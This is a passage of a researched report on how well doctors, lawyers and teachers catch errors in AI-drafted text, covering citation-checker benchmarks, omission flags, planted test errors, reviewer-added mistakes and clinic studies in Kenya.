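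Farzi and colleagues present a demonstration but report no test with lawyers. *CARE* (2026) reports a very small trial of a medical tool. Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, edited AI summaries with and without flags for important sentences that the summary had left out. With the flags, the share of true omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. However, the higher figure counts an omission as identified if the tool flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about it, and nobody scored the final summaries. The flags pointed to many real omissions, but the trial does not show that patients would have received more complete text.

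### Answering before seeing the draft

A clinic could also ask the doctor to decide on her answer before she sees the draft, which should reduce anchoring. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduced over-reliance in earlier research, and the experiment with trainee teachers supports it.

Answering before seeing the assistant's advice gives only partial protection. Chanda's physicians all did so, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 instances when the assistant was wrong. Scientific American describes experiments modelled on drone warfare in which people first classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, mostly correctly. A robot then gave random feedback, and people changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed with them.

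A doctor who writes a full reply before opening the draft also saves no time by having the draft. It would be quicker to note two or three things the reply must contain. For the feverish girl, the doctor might write "drinking? rash? kidneys?" and then check whether the draft covers them. This would take about ten seconds and would guard against omissions in particular, which most warnings don't. Nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment with AI drafts to patients, pupils or clients.

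### Citation checkers and their false alarms

Lawyers can already use AI to look for errors in citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI agents do this when they can search legal databases and the web. The Princeton team took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They invented cases, mismatched names and references, changed page numbers, altered a word or two in quotations and misstated what courts had decided. They also added 300 short AI-written statements of court rulings, most of them wrong.

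GPT-5, a model from August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors in the test set. This share is called recall. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, a share called precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55, or 55.0%

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84. It would raise about 207 flags, and about 122 of them would be false alarms. The benchmark has roughly four citations for every error, so a lawyer who followed up only the flags would have about half as much to check as if she looked up every citation, but she would miss about 16 errors.

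In a real brief, a larger share of the flags would probably be false, because errors are rarer there. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are faulty, but when the Princeton team had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, 6.57% of its citations were invented or had the wrong case name. At that error rate, if sound citations were falsely flagged as often as in the benchmark, only about one flag in eight would be right. The 6.57% excludes subtler faults such as misquotations, so the share of correct flags would be somewhat higher.

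Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had a better F1 score of 68.8%, with 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall. For every 100 errors, it would miss about 37 and raise about 20 false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a lawyer may care much more about recall, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and a missed error can end up before a judge. She might therefore prefer GPT-5 despite its lower F1 score, as long as she keeps following up its flags. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid.

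Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the free legal databases. A lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of American judgments, failed to find 132 genuine citations in the test set. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of these as errors, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of judgments often lack them. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a later court has overturned a case, so a lawyer who relies on a checker like this still has to check that herself.

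The excerpts typically contained only two citations, yet GPT-5 reached its limit of 30 search steps on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations. Newer models with higher search limits should do better. But the team tested the agents without lawyers. Some lawyers might use the flags as a starting point, while others might treat every unflagged citation as verified. Lawyers who relied on GPT-5 in the second way would miss about one in six of the planted errors.

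### Weeks of use, and planted errors as a routine test

Most of these experiments took a single session, while a doctor may see the same banner or coloured light every working day for years. A warning could lose its effect within a fortnight, or a doctor could learn from experience which signals to ignore.

The San Diego trial is one of the few to follow professionals for longer. Among the physicians who got AI drafts first, the median time spent reading before a reply was the same in the second three weeks as in the first, so they evidently didn't start rushing as the novelty wore off. But Tai-Seale and colleagues measured time and length, not errors, so the doctors could have been missing more errors in the sixth week than in the first.

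MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports a four-week experiment with 67 members of the public. Those who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at recognising misinformation without it. If doctors similarly lose their sense of what a good reply contains, their review could get worse over a year even if the drafts stay the same. No study seems to have followed professionals for weeks and counted the errors they missed in AI drafts.

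A hospital could routinely plant errors in AI drafts to see whether doctors catch them. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners react. The hospital's software would occasionally show a doctor an invented patient message with a faulty draft reply. If she tried to send the draft uncorrected, the software would block it and show her the error.

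If a doctor reviews 20 drafts a day and one in 50 is a test, she would get about eight tests a month, too few to judge her individually. A clinic with 20 such doctors would get about 170. If they caught 60% of the errors, the clinic could estimate its detection rate to within about seven percentage points. It could also see whether the rate fell over time, or rose after it introduced a traffic light.

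The tests might improve review as well as measure it, because doctors rarely learn which errors they have missed. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, also described by Scientific American, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones both reduced people's deference to faulty AI, though neither eliminated it. Planting errors also makes faults more common, which should help if reviewers pay less attention when a system is nearly always right.

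The tests take up doctors' time, and a planted error could do serious harm if it reached a real patient, so the software would have to prevent any from being sent. Doctors might learn to recognise the invented patients. They might also resent the tests if managers used the results to discipline them, and those who fear being caught out may focus on spotting tests instead of reading drafts. The clinic would only learn about the kinds of error it planted. If it planted misspelled drug names but never a missing question about a rash, it could get a high detection rate while its doctors went on missing omissions.

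No published trial seems to have tested routinely planted errors in AI drafts for any of the three professions. Law firms could try this most easily, because a partner can add one false quotation to a draft, ask a colleague to check the draft, and remove the quotation before anything is filed.

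## How reliable the final check is

A clinic that plants errors in its drafts can estimate what share of errors its doctors catch, but not how many mistakes reach patients. That also depends on how many drafts were wrong to begin with and on whether the doctors introduce mistakes of their own:

Remaining error rate = draft error rate × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer adds

The last term is the share of texts that were sound until the reviewer introduced an error, for example by deleting the word "not" while shortening a sentence.

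Suppose a clinic's software writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain one error each, and the doctors catch a third of the errors, about the same share as in Biro's experiment. They correct about 17 drafts and approve about 33 faulty ones. If their editing also adds errors to five correct drafts, about 38 patients get a faulty reply. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the next table.

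Better software may make doctors less watchful, because they see fewer errors. The table leaves out errors that reviewers add.

| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Detection rate | Faulty replies sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 30 | 33% | about 20 |
| 10 | 33% | about 7 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

If the share of faulty drafts falls from 5% to 1% and detection falls from 60% to 33%, the number of faulty replies that reach patients falls from 20 to about 7 per 1,000 drafts. Patients are better off even though the doctors check less well. Even if the doctors stopped checking, only half as many errors would get through as before. But if the share of faulty drafts falls only to 3%, the same drop in detection cancels the improvement.

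The formula counts all errors equally. If the better software no longer misspells drug names but still overlooks emergencies, the seven remaining errors could do more harm than the original 20. The clinic might also start using drafts for three times as many messages, in which case about 20 faulty replies would go out again.

### How often newer models get it wrong

There is no single draft error rate to put into the formula. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study in which Grolleau and colleagues examined 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Two contained invented content and 25 left out something relevant. If doctors caught a third of the errors of each type, about 13 of every 1,000 such summaries would still contain invented content and about 167 would still leave out something relevant. Most omissions were probably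 minor, since the study found only one summary with the potential to cause moderate harm.

A more thorough check finds many more omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software proposed ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged the proposals separately. Both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. The summaries may have been worse than those in Grolleau's study, but a list of possible omissions also makes real ones easier to notice.

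The two clinicians often disagreed about what mattered. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 proposed omissions, but both accepted only 71. A hospital's draft error rate can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on whose judgement the hospital uses.

The rate also varies with the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.1, on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. GPT-5.1, the best overall, scored 94.7 out of 100 for the quality of its decisions about diagnosis, but 54.2 for staging (working out how far the cancer has spread). Across the models, wrong decisions were the main problem in staging, while missing decisions were more common in planning the first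 tests and the follow-up after treatment.

More detailed, checklist-like instructions improved the models' decisions but also led to more claims that the patient's record did not support and more breaches of safety requirements. A hospital that uses such instructions to reduce omissions may therefore need its doctors to catch more unsupported claims. The test covered answers to clinical tasks, not letters to patients, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often drafts of those letters contain errors.

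No one seems to have published error rates for drafts to patients, pupils or clients from the strongest models available in December 2026. The nearest figure for lawyers comes from the Princeton team, which found a 6.57% rate of faulty citations for GPT-5.1.

### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) counted harmful AI recommendations in ordinary care, without planting any. They examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently.

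A clinical officer, not the AI, wrote the notes. She could then press a button to get advice from GPT-4o, and change her notes in response or ignore the advice. A panel of Kenyan physicians compared the original notes, the advice and the final record.

The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the responses (7.8%), including 37 that they considered a major safety concern. They judged that 67 of the 115 were reflected in the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly. The clinical officers had not acted on the other 48 (42%). That share is somewhat higher than the detection rate among Biro's doctors, but bad advice, unlike a bad draft, usually has no effect unless someone acts on it.

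Some of the 67 mistakes would probably have been in the record without the AI. The physicians were told to attribute a change to the AI only if it matched something specific in the advice and differed from the original notes, but the clinical officer might have written the same thing anyway. A later audit of the responses rated as major concerns found that many were judgement calls. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. In those cases the clinical officer had made the mistake and the AI had failed to flag it.

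The advice also removed or reduced a risk in the clinical officer's own notes in 118 consultations. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but its results list 67 as fully removed and 51 as partly removed. Counting both, nearly two records improved for every one that reflected harmful advice. The clinic network's follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

The comparison is less favourable when measured against the opportunities. The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, and the advice helped with only 22% of them, while 58% of the harmful recommendations ended up in the record. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinical officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The audit suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap. If the AI endorses a mistake already in the notes, it stays there unless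 the clinical officer changes it, but a helpful correction has no effect until she makes it.

All these numbers depend on the physicians' judgement. Usually only one physician assessed each record, and a single physician raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

The study also gives a rare count of errors that people add. In 13 consultations (0.9%), clinical officers introduced a new risk through a change unrelated to the AI's advice. If doctors reviewing AI drafts did this at the same rate, they would add about nine errors per 1,000 drafts. If 50 of those drafts were faulty and doctors caught a third of the errors, review would still be worthwhile, because it would remove about 17 errors and add nine. If only 10 were faulty, it would remove about three and add nine, and patients would be safer if the drafts went out unread.

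That last result is only an illustration and doesn't justify ending review. The clinical officers were deciding on treatment, and a doctor who trims a finished reply may well add fewer errors. But hardly anyone counts the mistakes that reviewers add, and these will make up a larger share of the remaining errors as drafts improve.

### The check that removed most of the errors

Some older figures make human review look much better. O'Kane and colleagues report that it cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If doctors alone had achieved this, they would have missed only about one faulty note in eight.

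The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional medical transcriptionist edited it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared each version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including through a billing or legal problem.

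| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then removed about half of those that were left. The physicians removed only 29% of all the errors, including minor ones, that the transcriptionists had missed.

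The transcriptionists had several advantages that a doctor reviewing an AI draft usually lacks. They could check any doubtful phrase against the recording. They corrected text as their job rather than between patients. They also had little reason to become complacent, since 96% of the drafts contained errors and the average draft had about 38. Many of these errors were obvious on the page, such as "cereal" for "serial" and a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. The study didn't measure how much each advantage contributed.

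The physicians' part of the check was closer to reviewing an AI draft, because they received fairly clean text in which about one note in seven had a serious error. They still had the advantage of having dictated the notes themselves, though half the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature.

Some physicians evidently signed notes without reading them closely. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word in the recording, she left a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant.

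The study is therefore good evidence that a trained editor with the source at hand can remove most errors from a poor draft. It is much weaker evidence of how well a busy doctor would catch errors in a fluent draft.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

In the speech-recognition study, the transcriptionist knew what was on the recording and the physician knew the patient, so each could catch errors the other might miss. When two doctors read the same AI draft with the same record, the second check adds less to the first.

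Suppose two doctors review each draft and each misses two-thirds of the errors, as Biro's doctors did. If their misses are independent, meaning that one doctor's miss makes the other's no more likely, both will miss 44% of the errors (⅔ × ⅔). Of 50 faulty drafts, 22 would get through, instead of 33 with one doctor. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, they will still miss 67%, and the second review will catch no further errors.

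Some errors are harder to see than others, so most pairs probably fall between these extremes, even if neither doctor knows what the other has done. If 25 of the 50 errors are fairly easy to see and each doctor misses a third of those, while nobody ever notices the other 25, each doctor still misses two-thirds overall. Together they miss about three of the easy errors and all 25 hard ones, so about 28 get through. Adding a third and a fourth doctor could reduce the total only to about 25.

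The second reviewer may also put in less effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people checked documents for errors. When a highly reliable person had already checked a document, the second person spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first checker was less reliable.

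Cymek's own experiments are more encouraging. Participants searched blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. Pairs found 71% of the letters when the second person could not see the first person's results, compared with 40% for people working alone. This was slightly better than the formula's prediction of about 64% for two independent searchers.

In another version, the second person saw marks that supposedly came from a partner and were nearly always right. These second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. Even so, when the marks stopped appearing towards the end, pairs still found 67% of the letters, while people working alone found 36%.

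These results probably don't carry over fully to AI drafts. Anyone who looked at the right part of the image could recognise an E, so a second search helped mostly by covering areas the first had missed. But a second doctor may read every word of the reply about the feverish girl and still not think to ask about a rash.

Hospitals have long used second checks for medicines, with modest results. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with double-checking, 29% fewer than the 2.98 with single checks. A later systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered hadn't established whether the second check was independent.

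The final check is often unreliable. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some second checks are "primed", which means that one nurse more or less confirms what the other has just told her. Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants carried out a median of one of the double-check's seven steps. A second person's signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone looked at the medicine again.

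An AI system could do the second review more cheaply, but it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the draft, such as the omissions that the AI judges tested by Fox and colleagues overlooked. A different method can help. In *OmitEHR*, both clinicians confirmed 71 of the omissions proposed by the tool, compared with 17 of those proposed by a more conventional AI judge based on GPT-5-mini. The tool and the judge did about equally well on the top-ranked proposal for each summary, so the tool's advantage appeared only when clinicians read further down the list.

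A second reviewer will probably help a clinic more by checking a different source than by repeating the first reviewer's reading. For example, a nurse who phones a young patient's mother can find out whether the girl is drinking. A law firm could ask a colleague to open each judgment and write down what the court decided before reading the brief's account of it.

### An error-free text or the professional's own work

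Measured against error-free text, 33 faulty replies in 1,000 are 33 failures of review, but they may still be an improvement on what the doctors would have written alone. If the doctors would have made 40 errors without AI, drafting and review together have prevented seven. If they would have made only 20, using AI drafts has added 13, even though review removed 17 errors from the drafts.

How reliable the signed speech-recognition notes seem depends on what they are compared with. After two rounds of review, 42% still contained at least one error, mostly a minor one, which looks bad against a perfect transcript. But they had about 0.3 errors per 100 words, while an earlier study by some of the same researchers found 0.45 in typed notes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different notes, but it gives no reason to think that typing would have been safer.

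AI text is sometimes better in one respect and worse in another. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67 for the AI's), but the AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Reviewers who only look for false statements would prefer the clinicians' notes, even though those notes apparently left out more.

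Clinical officers working alone in the Kenyan clinics were also far from error-free. The physicians had safety concerns about 37% of their original notes.

Penda Health later compared clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who didn't. By then, a new version of the tool checked notes automatically and marked its advice green, yellow or red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits and reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, but independent physicians rated the visits.

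A randomised trial in the network's clinics was less conclusive about patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Clinical officers with the tool wrote better notes and more often had an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinical officers didn't have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped patients a little or not at all.

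The trial also suggests that people with the final say can do harm by rejecting good advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, and the physicians judged the officers' response unjustified in 716. Since 82 alerts gave neutral or unsafe advice, at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to safe advice. A count of the AI errors that reviewers let through would not include these cases.

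In both Penda comparisons, the AI was checking a clinician's work, so they can't show whether a clinician checking an AI draft does better than one writing alone. The cataract study came closer to testing this, and its unaided answers were rated harmful more often than those that started from drafts. For a hospital deciding whether to introduce AI drafts, the comparison with unaided work is more useful, provided it reflects how doctors actually work without drafts. Without a draft, a doctor with 40 messages waiting may write a shorter reply, answer two days late or not answer at all.

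Once a hospital has adopted AI drafts, measuring replies against an error-free standard becomes more useful, because staff can see which mistakes still reach patients and what to fix next. This standard is also closer to how patients see the matter. If a girl is harmed by advice to take ibuprofen, it doesn't help her mother to hear that the doctor makes similar mistakes without a draft.

Some errors make an AI draft worse by both standards. The brief in *Noland*, with its 21 made-up quotations, was worse than an error-free one and almost certainly worse in this respect than the drafts its author had written before he gave them to ChatGPT, since hardly any lawyer who writes her own brief makes up that many quotations. But a wrong date in an AI worksheet may be no worse than what the class would have got anyway, because a teacher working alone late on a Sunday might well write 1665 for the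 Great Fire of London.
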